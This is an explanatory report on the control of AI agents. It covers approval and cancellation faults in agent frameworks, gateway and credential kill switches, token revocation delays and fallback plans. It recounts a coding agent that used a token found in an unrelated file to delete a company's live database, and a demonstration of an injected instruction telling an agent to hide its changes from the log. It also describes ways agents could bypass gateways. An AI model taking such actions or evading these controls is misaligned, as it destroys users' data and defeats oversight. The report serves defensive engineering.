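The frameworks differed most on timeouts. In CrewAI, the caller waited past the deadline, and the action went through anyway. The OpenAI Agents SDK rejected a time limit on a tool it couldn't interrupt. This is probably the best behaviour of the six, because the developer learns about the problem before the agent runs.

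Harnesses built without these frameworks can have the same fault. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes pressing Ctrl-C during a 30-second command in Crewroom, a desktop harness Joshi built. Crewroom immediately reported "aborted before completion", but in all three trials the command ran to the end and took effect. Joshi argues that a stop should also close any open approval requests, stop helper agents and tell the model accurately what happened. A model told that the command never finished may well run it again.

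### How often models trigger the parallel failure

The parallel failure can occur only when a model requests a sensitive action and another action in the same turn. To measure how often this happens, Khan ran five models on ten invented tasks, 100 times each. GPT-4o combined the two in 14 percent of the runs in which it called the sensitive tool, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 percent. The other three models almost never did, but the service that connected Khan to them seemed to suppress parallel requests. On more direct connections, the rate was 8 percent for Llama 3.3, 2 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash and still zero for DeepSeek V4-flash. Rates also varied widely between tasks, with GPT-4o combining the actions in 75 of 100 attempts at one clean-up task. All these models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, which may behave differently.

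Khan then connected live models to LangGraph, using the three tasks most likely to cause trouble. In 215 of 1,200 runs, the sensitive action happened while approval was pending.

| Model | Runs in which the action took place during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek (deepseek-chat) | 0 of 300 |

Whenever a model requested the actions together, the sensitive one ran. GPT-4o gave similar results on LlamaIndex Workflows (121 of 300) and LangGraph.js (143 of 300).

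Khan picked the tasks for their high rates, so the overall rate of 18 percent is not an estimate for ordinary use. The result also depends on the test's workflow, which put the approval on one branch and the sensitive action on another. If a developer had put the approval directly in front of that action, LangGraph should have held the action and run only the harmless lookups beside it. The live runs confirm that models produce parallel plans and that the frameworks carry them out, but they don't show that a well-placed approval fails.

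The fault mostly stayed latent on more ordinary work. Khan ran GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. The models often looked up several things at once but usually made changes one at a time. None of the 71 turns with a request for a sensitive action also included a request for a lookup. GPT-4o made two changes together in 9 of its 52 turns with a sensitive action, and Claude never did.

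The models tend to be this cautious, but the frameworks don't enforce it, and the tendency depends on the task. When Khan asked GPT-4o for two independent changes, such as deploying software and notifying the team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. Of the benchmark's 115 shop tasks, 45 need at least two changes.

Khan also searched the frameworks' public bug trackers and found 13 reports of similar failures. Six concerned repeated work, five concerned parallel approvals and two concerned work that continued after a cancellation. The reports on parallel approvals describe trouble matching answers to the right request. None of them describes an action taken while somebody was still deciding, though a user might not notice one. The reports show that repeated and late work happens outside Khan's tests, but not how often.

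### A gate outside the framework

Khan argues that if an approval pauses only one of several parallel actions, a framework has three choices. It can run the actions one after another, which is slower. It can let the other actions proceed. Or it can check each action, just before it takes place, with a component that knows whether the run is waiting for a decision. A framework could include such a component, but a company that uses several frameworks would depend on each of them to build and maintain it.

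Khan therefore built SoundGate, a separate program that must approve each action. Unlike a model gateway, SoundGate lets the agent keep calling its model and controls only the agent's actions in the outside world. Before the sales agent emails a customer, the email tool sends SoundGate the run's ID and a key that identifies the action, such as "closing email, customer 812". SoundGate replies that the tool may go ahead, must wait or must not act.

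SoundGate's rules match the four conditions. It holds a sensitive action until someone approves it. After a rejection, it keeps refusing that action even if the agent requests it again. It refuses a key it has already released in the same run, so a restarted step can't charge the card twice. Once someone cancels a run, it refuses all further requests from that run. The worker thread could still finish preparing the price list but couldn't publish it.

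When Khan routed actions through SoundGate in the live LangGraph tests, none of the 1,200 runs let an action through early. He also tested whether SoundGate blocked legitimate work, using 20 customer service conversations from τ-bench with immediate approval. It released all 20 changes the agent tried to make. The check took a median of 1.1 milliseconds per change, in conversations that lasted more than half a minute. Saving each decision to disk, so that it survives a crash, raises the typical delay to about 7 to 11 milliseconds, still far less time than a person takes to decide. Khan wrote both the gate and the tests, and 20 conversations is a small trial, but the short delay is plausible because the check is simple.

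The protection depends on every action passing through SoundGate. The Python code that connects a tool is only 22 lines long, but a company has to find and connect every tool that can change something. If a developer forgets the tool that issues refunds, refunds will bypass the gate without warning. Khan supplies a program that looks for unconnected tools, though it can miss some. On Linux, a company can also block the tools' network access to everything except SoundGate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error, which somebody will probably notice. Approved actions would need their own permitted route out, such as a proxy next to the gate, and changes to shared files need separate restrictions.

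Each refund also needs its own key, which every retry must reuse. If a retry gets a new key, SoundGate can't detect the duplicate, and if two different refunds share a key, it blocks the second.

When SoundGate is unavailable, connected tools must refuse to act, so an outage halts the agents' sensitive work. An action can also wait indefinitely for an absent approver, unless the company sets a deadline after which the action is denied. SoundGate can't recall an action it has released, such as a payment already sent to the bank.

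A company could instead rebuild its agents on Temporal, a system that records each completed task so that a long process can resume after a crash. Khan found that Temporal didn't repeat completed work when it resumed. But parallel actions still ran while an approval was pending, and work that finished after a timeout still took effect. Cancelling worked only for tasks that regularly checked in with Temporal. Moving to Temporal would therefore prevent the double charge but not the premature email.

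### Fixes since the study

The frameworks have changed since Khan tested them, but the main problems seem to remain. Khan tested LangGraph 1.2.7, and version 1.2.24 came out on 20 November, according to LangChain's *langgraph 1.2.24* (2026). LangChain's guide to approvals still tells developers that a resumed step restarts from the beginning, but it doesn't warn that parallel actions can run during a pause. As of July, LangGraph's maintainers had fixed several related bugs, but a request for a pause that covers parallel approvals properly was still open.

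In version 1.4.6 of its main library, LangChain added an option to pause separately for each tool call, so a manager can answer each request on its own. It covers only the calls that a developer has marked for approval. LangChain plans to make this option the default in the next major release. LangGraph has had time limits for individual steps since version 1.2.0, but only for asynchronous ones. Its graceful shutdown waits for the current round to finish, so it doesn't prevent the actions in that round.

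*Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) compares the stop controls in newer versions of several frameworks, using official documentation and released code. When a developer cancels a run in version 0.24.0 of the OpenAI Agents SDK, synchronous tools keep running. CrewAI 1.15.28 has limits on time and steps but no command to cancel a run. It lets developers run a check before each tool call, which could serve as an approval step, but Zhan and colleagues note that some errors in the check let the call go ahead.

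The comparison doesn't include LlamaIndex Workflows or Microsoft Agent Framework, so it is less clear whether their faults remain. Khan's tests need no model or API key, so a company that uses either framework can cheaply run similar ones to check for the faults before it adopts a new version.

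## Cutting agents off from their models: CrowdStrike and ServiceNow

CrowdStrike launched its AI Kill Switch at a conference in Barcelona on 3 November 2026. It blocks an agent's calls to its model without disabling the agent's tools, whereas SoundGate lets the agent keep calling its model and checks what the agent does. ServiceNow had shown a switch in May that withdraws an agent's permissions.

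CrowdStrike added its kill switch quickly. In early September its product chief, AJ Shipley, said in an interview that the company had no kill switch, at least not in the form customers might expect, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike's Falcon Guardian shrinks an AI agent's blast radius* (2026). The gateway it now sells with the switch was still in pre-beta testing that week.

### How a gateway refuses an agent's calls

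CrowdStrike's switch works at a gateway between the agent's harness and the model provider. Falcon Guardian, the company's security product for agents, includes a gateway called Falcon AI Gateway. The switch can also use another company's gateway, according to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026).

Suppose the wholesaler's security team decides to stop an agent that sets prices. An administrator blocks the agent's model in the console. The harness finishes its current tool call, adds the result to the history and asks the model for the next step. The gateway returns an error, so the agent can't plan further. The provider keeps serving other customers, and the agent's code, memory and credentials stay where they are. Access returns only when a person restores it, according to Subin's CNBC report, *CrowdStrike launches AI kill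 switch that it says can stop internal agents* (2026).

The switch is less precise than this example suggests. CrowdStrike says it cuts off "designated AI models and providers", and lists blocking by type of agent as "coming soon". If the wholesaler runs 40 agents on one model and blocks that model, all 40 may stop. Some gateways can give each agent its own key, so an administrator can cancel one agent's key separately, but the company has to set up those keys before an emergency.

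### What CrowdStrike sold and what it announced

| Control | Status in early November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Blocking chosen models or providers at a gateway | Available |
| Blocking one type of agent at a gateway | Coming soon |
| Ending an agent's process on a computer | Planned soon, no date |
| Containment across identities, cloud services, business software and browsers | In development |
| Preventing unapproved agents from running on managed computers | Separate Falcon Guardian feature, announced in September |

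Many press accounts credited the switch with more than this, and CrowdStrike was partly responsible. Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026) quotes the company's press release, which says a defender can "terminate it where it runs", stop the agent from relaunching and cut off its network access. The release later switches to the future tense. CrowdStrike's business chief, Daniel Bernard, also talked to CNBC about killing a process "at the root". CrowdStrike (2026) was more careful on its own blog, where it described control over model access now and a foundation for wider containment.

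Subin repeated the broad claim but also explained that the switch works through gateways. *Ügynök-likvidátort rakott a Falcon Guardianbe a CrowdStrike* (2026), from the Hungarian technology site HWSW, said customers could already stop an agent, prevent it from restarting and cut its network access. At launch, the switch would only have stopped a coding agent on a laptop from getting new answers from its model, but a reader could easily conclude that it would end the agent's process.

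Customers can put together some of the missing functions themselves. Administrators can list the agents allowed to run on managed computers, and Falcon Guardian blocks all others, SiliconANGLE reported in September. Removing an agent from the list should prevent it from starting again, and the company can end the current process with its usual endpoint tools. But the administrator then has to take three separate actions, probably under pressure, whereas a kill switch is meant to require only one.

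### What a model cut-off leaves running

At 13:59, a minute before the block, the wholesaler's pricing agent started a command that recalculates 60,000 prices and publishes them. The command takes 20 minutes and doesn't need the model, so it finishes at 14:19, and the wrong prices go live 19 minutes after the team cut the agent off from its model.

The model's last answer can also cause problems, because one answer can contain several tool calls, as Khan's tests showed. If an answer that arrived just before 14:00 contained tool calls for five changes to the product catalogue, the harness can make all five before it next contacts the gateway.

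The agent had also added two jobs to the server's scheduler the day before. At 02:00 the first job runs an ordinary script that copies prices to the web shop as usual, using the agent's credentials, which the block hasn't revoked. The second job starts a new run of the agent, which fails at its first model call. An administrator who sees only the failed run may wrongly assume that the block has stopped both jobs.

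Some agents never use the gateway, such as a coding agent that a developer runs with a personal subscription. The company can make this harder by keeping its provider keys only in the gateway and blocking direct connections to model providers at the office firewall. CrowdStrike's software can also inspect and control an agent's network traffic on a managed computer. None of this stops an agent that uses a model stored on the laptop, or an agent built into a vendor's business software.

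Restoring access also carries a risk. If the harness has been retrying its last call, the agent may continue with the same history as soon as the administrator lifts the block. If a malicious instruction in that history caused the problem, the model will receive it again. The team should therefore end the session and check the agent's memory before restoring access.

### When the gateway itself fails

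A company that sends all its agents' model calls through a gateway also has to decide what happens if the gateway crashes. It can block all calls until the gateway is repaired (failing closed), which stops every agent, including those that were working properly. Or it can let the agents contact the provider directly (failing open). Work then continues, but the kill switch has no effect, and an attacker who has taken over an agent has a reason to crash the gateway.

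A company may make this choice without noticing. If only the gateway holds the provider keys, the agents can't call the provider directly, so the system fails closed. For the system to fail open, each harness needs its own spare key. An agent that can read the harness's files may find that key and use it to bypass the gateway at any time.

A gateway can also keep running but lose contact with the service that supplies its rules. It can then apply the last rules it received, so a model that the team blocked before the interruption stays blocked. The gateway won't receive new blocks until the connection returns. Using the last rules is probably the best default for a short interruption, but it would be a poor one for an outage that lasts all day.

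CrowdStrike's product page doesn't say what happens to agents' calls if the gateway fails, so customers should ask before they buy. An agent that summarises public news can do little damage, so its calls could go through unchecked (fail open), while calls from an agent that pays suppliers should be blocked (fail closed). A second gateway would make outages rarer, but wouldn't help if a faulty rule reached both gateways at once. A faulty rule that reached millions of computers caused CrowdStrike's own outage in 2024.

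### ServiceNow's demonstration

ServiceNow's AI Control Tower is a management plane that lists a company's agents, models and MCP servers, including those on other vendors' platforms. *Your company's AI could delete everything in 9 seconds* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that at ServiceNow's conference in Las Vegas in May, chief executive Bill McDermott promised a kill switch that could pause, redirect or stop any agent in the enterprise in a single action. ServiceNow also offered companies the product free for a year, and put its value at $2 million.

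The company's president, Amit Zavery, then demonstrated the switch with a simulated attack. An alert showed that someone had hidden an instruction in an agent telling it to ignore the pricing rules, set shipping to $1 and leave the change out of the log. When Zavery pressed one button, the Control Tower revoked the agent's permissions, traced its actions across the systems it had used and opened a top-priority security incident.

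This demonstration changed the agent's permissions. Lichtenberg doesn't report that it ended the agent's process or blocked its access to its model. A real agent in this state might keep calling its model and trying to change prices, but the pricing system would reject the changes. Orders customers had already placed with $1 shipping would remain, although the trace could help staff find them.

To revoke an agent's permissions, the Control Tower needs a record of them. For this it relies on Veza, a company ServiceNow bought earlier in 2026, whose software maps more than 30 billion permissions held by people, machines and AI. Armis, another recent purchase, extends the inventory to industrial machinery and medical devices. The systems the agent uses still have to carry out the revocation. If a company hasn't connected one of them, the Control Tower may have no record of the agent's access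 to it.

Unlike a model cut-off, ServiceNow's approach can work on an agent that bypasses the gateway, as long as the agent uses permissions on the map, and it doesn't affect other agents on the same model. But the demonstration used a scripted attack and an alert that had already arrived, so it couldn't show how long detection would take in a real company or how many systems would carry out its commands.

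### Nine seconds at PocketOS

McDermott used a real incident to motivate the demonstration. Lichtenberg's article calls the company "Rabbit OS", but the details match PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, published a first-hand account in April 2026, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. He wrote that the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its volume-level backups in nine seconds with a single request to Railway, the company's hosting provider.

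The agent had been doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials, which it tried to fix by deleting a storage volume at Railway. It searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Someone had created that token for managing web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete live data. Railway didn't ask for confirmation, and it kept the backups in the same volume as the database.

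The disruption lasted more than 30 hours, and PocketOS eventually recovered the data, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public record of AI incidents, lists significant data loss, but this may refer to the loss before the recovery.

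A person watching would probably have made no difference, although McDermott described this as what an agent can do "when no one's watching". If a monitor had raised an alarm as soon as the request left, and an analyst had taken 30 seconds to open the alert and another 30 to read it and press the switch, the database would already have been gone for 51 seconds.

An analyst who cut off the model faster wouldn't have saved it either. When the nine seconds began, the model had already chosen the deletion and the harness had sent the request, so blocking the next model call would have had no effect on Railway's servers. ServiceNow's method might have worked if it had revoked the right token before Railway accepted the request. But that token belonged to a different task, so a list of the agent's own permissions might not have included it.

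### Which decisions to automate

Preventing the deletion required a check on the request before it was sent. CrowdStrike offers hooks that inspect what an agent is doing and enforce rules inside Cursor, Claude Code and several other coding agents. A company could use such a hook to hold any request to delete live storage, as long as the hook recognises the request. The hold has to be automatic, but a person could then take ten minutes to decide whether to release the request, and the database would stay intact in the meantime.

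The PocketOS agent had also shown an earlier warning sign when it read a token from a file unrelated to its task. An automatic rule could have paused the agent at that point, before the nine seconds began. If the search turned out to be legitimate, someone could have let the agent continue.

False alarms limit how broadly a company can cut agents off automatically. Suppose its agents make 200,000 tool calls a day and a detector wrongly flags one in 10,000, which produces 20 false alarms a day. If each alarm pauses one agent for five minutes, the company loses 100 minutes of agent work a day. Blocking a model that the whole company uses would instead stop every agent on that model 20 times a day, and staff would soon turn the detector off.

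It therefore makes sense to automate narrow, reversible actions and leave wide cut-offs to people. CrowdStrike roughly follows this division, saying that Falcon Guardian can help drive automatic containment by blocking an agent's malicious behaviour as it happens, whereas a person has to trigger the kill switch. The automatic part needs the customer's help because, as Shipley told SiliconANGLE, only the customer knows how critical each of its systems is. A detector can't distinguish a disposable test database from the only copy of the bookings unless someone has labelled them.

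A human decision is fast enough when damage builds up slowly. The wholesaler's mailer, for example, is sending a false discount to 400 customers. If it uses the model to write each email and sends one every ten seconds, the whole list takes about 67 minutes. If a salesperson notices the mistake after ten minutes and gets an administrator to block the model five minutes later, about 310 customers never receive the email, though the wholesaler still has to explain the mistake to the other 90.

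### The case for containment, and the vendors' reply

Critics of kill switches argue that companies press them too late and should do more to limit what agents can reach. *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* (Smith, 2026), an opinion piece for TechRadar, has the standfirst "The kill switch is dead. Containment isn't." In *CrowdStrike AI Kill Switch targets rogue AI agents*, Radauskas (2026) reported that experts think detection has to come first, because people won't press a switch if they haven't noticed a problem.

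Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research company Gartner, called CrowdStrike's switch "an emergency brake, not a rewind button", as Slashdot reported. The switch may prevent further actions, but it may not undo changes to systems or recall messages the agent has already sent. Kaushik added that its value depends on how quickly the company detects a problem, which environments the switch covers, and whether an attacker has compromised the security system itself.

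The PocketOS incident is good evidence for the critics. If the token had allowed only changes to web domains, Railway would have refused the deletion, however badly the agent behaved. Separate backups would have made recovery much easier. Neither measure requires anyone to detect a rogue agent or react in time.

Vendors now sell containment too. CrowdStrike's Agentic IdP gives each agent its own identity and grants access only for the length of a task. In Shipley's example, a finance employee asks an agent for a report, and the agent requests access to a developer's code repository. The product denies the request because an agent can't have more access than the person who started it. That rule might not have protected PocketOS. The agent in that case used a token it had found in a file, and a developer there may well have had permission to delete the database.

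Vendors defend kill switches by arguing that some agents will get past whatever limits a company sets. *AI Agent Kill Switch*, a page by Straiker, a security vendor with its own switch, says that a guardrail blocks a single action, while a kill switch stops the agent from continuing. An agent that fails at one forbidden action may try another route, so blocking single actions may not be enough. Straiker's chief executive, Ankur Shah, told SecurityBrief US that "'open a ticket' is not an incident response plan" for software that works outside business hours.

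CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, compared the switch to a car's airbag, according to 杨 (2026), in *CrowdStrike 宣称能立即阻止失控 AI 智能体*, a report for the Chinese news site DoNews. He argued that even a carefully designed car needs protection for when something goes wrong. Bernard preferred to compare it to a circuit breaker. Both comparisons would fit the company's automatic blocking better, because airbags and circuit breakers work automatically, while a person has to press CrowdStrike's switch.

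The vendors are right that limits alone aren't enough. Permissions are often too broad, as the token at PocketOS was, and even permissions an agent needs, such as emailing customers, can let it do harm. A company still gets more protection per hour of work from narrowing its tokens and separating its backups, because those measures limit the damage from fast mistakes as well as slow ones. It should probably do both before spending much on a kill switch.

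### Keeping the business running after a shutdown

A company that depends on its agents may hesitate to stop them. If a faulty pricing agent shares a model with 39 others, blocking the model also stops the agents that answer customers and prepare invoices. An administrator who expects this to disrupt work for a day may wait for more evidence while the pricing agent does more damage.

Some vendors try to reduce this disruption by stopping fewer agents. JetStream Security's *JetStream Releases 'AI Kill Switch' to Shut Down Individual Agents* advertises a switch that halts one compromised agent within seconds and leaves the rest running. This would be useful when a single agent overspends or misbehaves, but less so when the fault is in a model or connector that many agents share, because the company might then have to stop them all.

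The order to stop agents may also come from outside the company. US lawmakers have proposed requiring AI developers to be able to shut down dangerous models, and McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that such a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world. A company would lose every agent that runs on the model, including those that were working properly.

A fallback plan should therefore cover each agent's job and the checks that staff need to make before restarting it. The wholesaler's plan might look like this:

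| Agent's job | While the agent is off | Before it restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Setting prices | Web shop keeps the last approved price list | Compare live prices with that list |
| Answering customers | Staff handle urgent messages, and an automatic reply warns of delays | Find messages that the agent left half-finished |
| Paying suppliers | Two employees approve urgent payments by hand | Match every payment to an invoice |
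| Ordering stock | Buyers reorder the best-selling goods from a fixed list | Cancel duplicate orders |

The gateway needs separate procedures for outages and safety stops. It should switch to another model provider when one has an outage, but refuse an agent's calls to every provider when the company has stopped that agent for misbehaving.

Manual work also needs people who know how to do it. If an agent has prepared the invoices for two years, the employee who used to prepare them may have left. A company can check whether its staff can still do the work with a short drill. The wholesaler could block the invoicing agent's model on a quiet day and have staff prepare invoices by hand for two hours. It would time how long the administrator took to find the right control and note which jobs kept running after the block. For the payment agent, it would be safer to start with a test copy that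 can't move real money.

At least one drill should take place at night, when the person with permission to press the switch may be asleep. The team should also practise turning the agents back on. After a four-hour stop, a customer service agent might find 900 unanswered emails and start replying to all of them at once, including those staff have already answered by phone. The wholesaler could let it answer 20, check the replies and then release the rest in batches.

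## Okta's kill switch and how long a revoked agent keeps working

Okta's kill switch works on an agent's credentials, which stay valid if the agent is only cut off from its model. Many companies already use Okta to sign in their employees, and Okta now issues access tokens to their agents too, so it can stop issuing them to an agent that misbehaves. But the agent may already hold a token, and many systems will accept that token until it expires.

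### Three things to disable

Okta released its agent product, Okta for AI Agents, on 30 April 2026, according to Okta's *New AI release highlights* (2026). When it announced the product in March, Okta said it could "instantly revoke all access tokens" of an agent that strayed from its task. In June, Okta wrote on its blog that an administrator could cut off an agent's access to connected systems in one action.

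Okta's support page describes more work, telling administrators to disable the agent's record, the application linked to it and the authorization server that issues its tokens. Each has a part in giving the agent access. Suppose a salesperson at the wholesaler asks the sales agent to look up an order. She signs in through the linked application. The agent, which has its own record in Okta, exchanges the proof of her sign-in for a temporary token. It then exchanges that token for an access token at the authorization server that protects the order system, as Okta's developer documentation describes.

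Once an administrator has disabled all three, the agent can't get new tokens. The tokens it already holds stay valid until they expire or the administrator revokes them, a fourth step that someone in a hurry could easily forget.

An administrator who changes only the agent's record in Okta has done even less to stop it. Okta says that deactivating an agent doesn't affect its credentials or its users' sign-on settings. Deleting the agent removes it from Okta but not from the platform where it runs.

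Disabling the authorization server can also stop agents that the company wants to keep running. In October, Okta (2026) began letting companies put several MCP servers behind one authorization server. If the wholesaler did this, disabling the authorization server would presumably stop every other agent that gets its tokens there. The wholesaler should find out before an emergency which agents share an authorization server.

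GDP Labs' *Agent Lifecycle*, a guide to another agent management product, describes a "permanent kill switch" that, like Okta's, leaves an agent's existing tokens working. Those tokens stay valid until they expire.

### What Okta has added since June

In June, Okta's kill switch had no automatic trigger. On the support page, Okta advised companies that needed a fast response to set up alerts in their security monitoring software and keep written instructions for whoever answers them. The blog post listed an automatic trigger as "coming soon". Okta planned to raise an agent's risk score when it detected signs of trouble, and then disable the agent automatically.

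Six months later, Okta doesn't appear to have released this. Its monthly list of new features runs to December and contains no trigger based on an agent's behaviour. In September, Okta (2026) described its recent purchase of Permiso Security, whose software looks for suspicious behaviour by people and AI agents. That software could supply the detection that an automatic trigger needs. Okta also announced a feature that finds and reverses unapproved changes to permissions. This feature might catch an agent that gained extra access, but not one that misused the access it already had.

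In December, Okta added a faster way to stop agents that use its Agent Gateway. Okta's gateway handles an agent's calls to tools on MCP servers, whereas CrowdStrike's handles an agent's calls to its model. When an administrator deactivates an agent, Okta's gateway starts rejecting the agent's requests, usually within seconds, even if its token hasn't expired. Okta also began logging these rejections, so a security team can see if a deactivated agent is still sending requests (Okta, 2026).

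According to Okta, the gateway works with any agent that can connect to an external MCP server, including Claude Code and GitHub Copilot. It keeps the credentials for the tools inside Okta, where the agent can't read or leak them. But the gateway protects only the tools behind it. Okta acknowledged in a June blog post that coding assistants often get access through API keys saved in configuration files. An agent with such a key for the bug tracker can bypass the gateway, and the key will keep working after an administrator deactivates the agent in Okta.

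A person still has to start the shutdown. If an alert arrives at 02:00 and the administrator on call deactivates the agent at 02:25, an agent that makes ten calls a second will have made 15,000 calls in between. The few seconds the gateway takes add little to that.

### Why systems accept revoked tokens

An access token is often a short piece of text that identifies the agent, its permissions and an expiry time. The issuer signs the text with a private key. Any system with the matching public key can then check that the token is genuine and hasn't expired, and let the agent in without contacting the issuer. This check doesn't show whether the issuer has since revoked the token.

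This method is fast and works even when the issuer is offline, but the token doesn't change when the issuer revokes it. Subramanian and Sengupta call revocation "extremely hard or even impossible" when the receiver does all the checking itself (*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, 2026). Revoking the agent's tokens in Okta, the fourth step, may therefore have no effect on a system that never checks with Okta.

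### How many calls a revoked agent can make

Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, gives a simple formula for the worst case when a token stops working only at its expiry:

unauthorised calls ≤ calls per second × token lifetime in seconds

An agent that makes 10 calls a second with a one-hour token can make up to 10 × 3,600 = 36,000 calls after the company revokes its access. With a five-minute token, the maximum is 10 × 300 = 3,000.

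The agent reaches the maximum only if it got its token just before the revocation. If the revocation comes at a random point in the token's life, the agent makes half as many calls on average, 18,000 or 1,500. The formula also assumes that the agent can't renew its access. If the company leaves a refresh token working, the agent can get another access token and continue.

An agent can make ten calls a second by writing a script that makes them in a loop. It is likely to be slower if it consults its model before each call, since the model may take several seconds to answer. If the model writes each email, the wholesaler's mailer might send one every ten seconds. Suppose an administrator disables it after 15 minutes, when it has sent 90 of its 400 emails. If it started with a new one-hour token, the token has 45 minutes left and the mailer can send another 270 emails. With five-minute tokens,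 it can send at most 30 more.

### Ways to shorten the delay

Shortening token lifetimes is the easiest remedy, because the receiving systems don't have to change. But agents then have to renew their tokens more often, so an outage at the issuer stops their work sooner. If Okta were unavailable for 20 minutes, every agent with five-minute tokens would lose access, while many with one-hour tokens would keep working.

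A receiving system can instead check each token with the issuer, or with a separate validation service, every time an agent uses it. Subramanian and Sengupta consider the extra delay acceptable in most cases. Elastic, a search software company, uses roughly this method. When an administrator revokes an agent's connection, its tokens stop working at the next validation. Some systems save time by storing the issuer's response, so a system that stores it for a minute may accept a revoked token for up to a minute.

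These checks could also help with sub-agents. In an example from Subramanian and Sengupta's proposed design, a traveller gives a coordinating agent a $5,000 budget for a trip to Paris, and that agent gives a flight agent $1,500 of it. Each token is tied to the one before it, so if the traveller revokes the coordinator's permission, a booking service that checks the whole chain will also refuse the flight agent. This would ease the problem South called largely unsolved, but only at services that check every link.

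The issuer can also notify receiving systems of a revocation as soon as it happens. The Shared Signals Framework is a standard for sending security events between different companies' systems, and CAEP, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, defines events such as the end of a session. Okta can send these events to other security vendors, but an administrator has to set up a stream and configure each receiver to accept it (Okta, 2025). The response is then up to the receiver. A receiver that is offline won't receive the event until it reconnects, and it can hold up the whole process if the issuer waits for every receiver to confirm.

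The Global Token Revocation draft, a proposed internet standard, goes further by defining a direct request to revoke. An identity provider or security tool sends an app a user's identifier, and the app is supposed to revoke all that user's tokens and require a new sign-in. An app that checks only signatures and expiry dates would still need a way to recognise the access tokens it has already issued.

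The issuer can also limit the number of calls, as South suggested for the mailer. A token with a budget of 50 calls allows at most 50 after a revocation, however fast the agent works. To continue, the agent has to contact the issuer, which refuses to renew the token. The table compares the methods for an agent that makes 10 calls a second:

| Method | Most calls after revocation | Main drawback |
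|---|---|---|
| One-hour token | 36,000 | Long wait for expiry |
| Five-minute token | 3,000 | Issuer outage soon stops every agent |
| Check with the issuer, answer remembered for one minute | About 600 | Extra delay, and dependence on the issuer |
| Event that reaches the receiver in two seconds | 20 | Every receiver has to support it |
| Budget of 50 calls | 50 | A reliable count of every call |

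If three systems accept the same token, they need a shared count of the agent's calls. Otherwise, the agent can make 50 calls to each system. Keeping a shared count means contacting a central service for every call, which the budget was supposed to avoid.

### Parakhin's simulation

Parakhin, a data engineer at Okta, compared four of these methods in a simulation. In the main scenario, an agent that synchronises sales records makes 100 calls per "tick", an abstract unit of time. The company revokes the agent's access at the start.

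| Method | Setting | Calls after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry alone | Token lasts 60 ticks | 6,000 |
| Checks on use | One check every 23 ticks | 2,400 |
| Immediate push | Message takes 5 ticks to arrive | 500 |
| Call budget | 50 calls | 50 |

The simulation gave the same results in all ten runs because nothing in this scenario was random. Each figure follows from the settings. For example, 100 calls per tick for 60 ticks makes 6,000. The runs confirm that the program follows Parakhin's formulas, but they provide little evidence of how real systems behave.

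The settings also explain why checks on use did so badly. The agent could make 2,300 calls in the 23 ticks between token checks. Checking every call would have allowed far fewer. But Parakhin's calculation favored this method by using a network delay of one tick, compared with five for the push. With a five-tick delay, the formula would have given 2,800 calls instead of 2,400.

Parakhin's other two scenarios produced different rankings. In the first, a bank revokes the access of a payment agent that has delegated work to others. These agents are much slower. The push allowed an average of 15 calls, expiry 30, the budget 32 and the checks 35. The budget did no better than expiry because slow agents took a long time to use it up. In the second, the system detects a sudden burst of activity and revokes access automatically. Checks every ten ticks allowed about 11 calls and the budget 16, but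 the push allowed 108 because its message took ten ticks to arrive. Expiry allowed almost 3,000 because the tokens would have outlasted the simulation.

The simulations had at most ten agents. The limit of 50 calls applies to each permission separately, so an agent with 20 permissions could make 1,000 calls. A lower limit reduces the damage but requires agents to renew their access more often. Parakhin calculates that an agent has to renew on 2 percent of calls with a limit of 50, and on 10 percent with a limit of 10.

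The number of calls is also a poor measure of harm. PocketOS lost its live database to a single request, which any of these budgets would have allowed. Parakhin acknowledges that an attacker could use the remaining calls for the most damaging actions, and that revocation can't remove information an agent has already read. He concludes that agents making more than about ten calls a second shouldn't hold tokens limited only by time. That threshold seems too strict for an agent that reads public price lists and too lenient for one that can delete a database.

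### When an agent uses an employee's credentials

It is harder to revoke only the agent's access when the agent signs in as an employee, which was common in the NewCore survey that Zorz reported. Suppose a salesperson lets an AI assistant on her laptop use her logged-in browser and an API token she created. At 11:00 the assistant starts giving customers the wrong discounts.

An administrator can clear the salesperson's sessions in Okta, which also revokes her refresh tokens, according to Okta's *Configure Universal Logout*. Universal Logout can extend this to connected apps that support it, such as the security product Axonius. Axonius' *Configuring Okta Universal Logout* explains that Universal Logout ends all the user's sessions, revokes all her API tokens and requires her to sign in again. The salesperson may lose access in the middle of a customer call, and any harmless script that uses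 one of her tokens will stop too.

Axonius ends the salesperson's sessions but doesn't disable her account, so she can sign in again immediately. If the assistant uses her browser, it regains access when she does. To prevent this, the administrator has to disable her account, which also locks her out, or end the assistant's process before she signs in again.

The salesperson can also lose access while her agent keeps it. Okta's *Universal Logout revocations* says that each app manages the tokens it issues, so a key she created inside an app may keep working. Elastic warns that removing a user from the identity provider doesn't automatically revoke that user's agent connections. Unless an administrator revokes them by hand, a former employee's agent could keep reading the company's data.

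Agents that share a credential cause similar trouble. Suppose five agents at the wholesaler use the same API key and one of them misbehaves. If an administrator cancels the key, all five stop. To keep the other four working, someone has to create a new key and install it in each of them before cancelling the old one, and the faulty agent can keep working in the meantime. Okta's *The AI security blind spot in your enterprise* uses this problem to promote the company's gateway, where an administrator can revoke one agent's access without replacing keys in every app. The argument is sound for apps that agents can reach only through the gateway.

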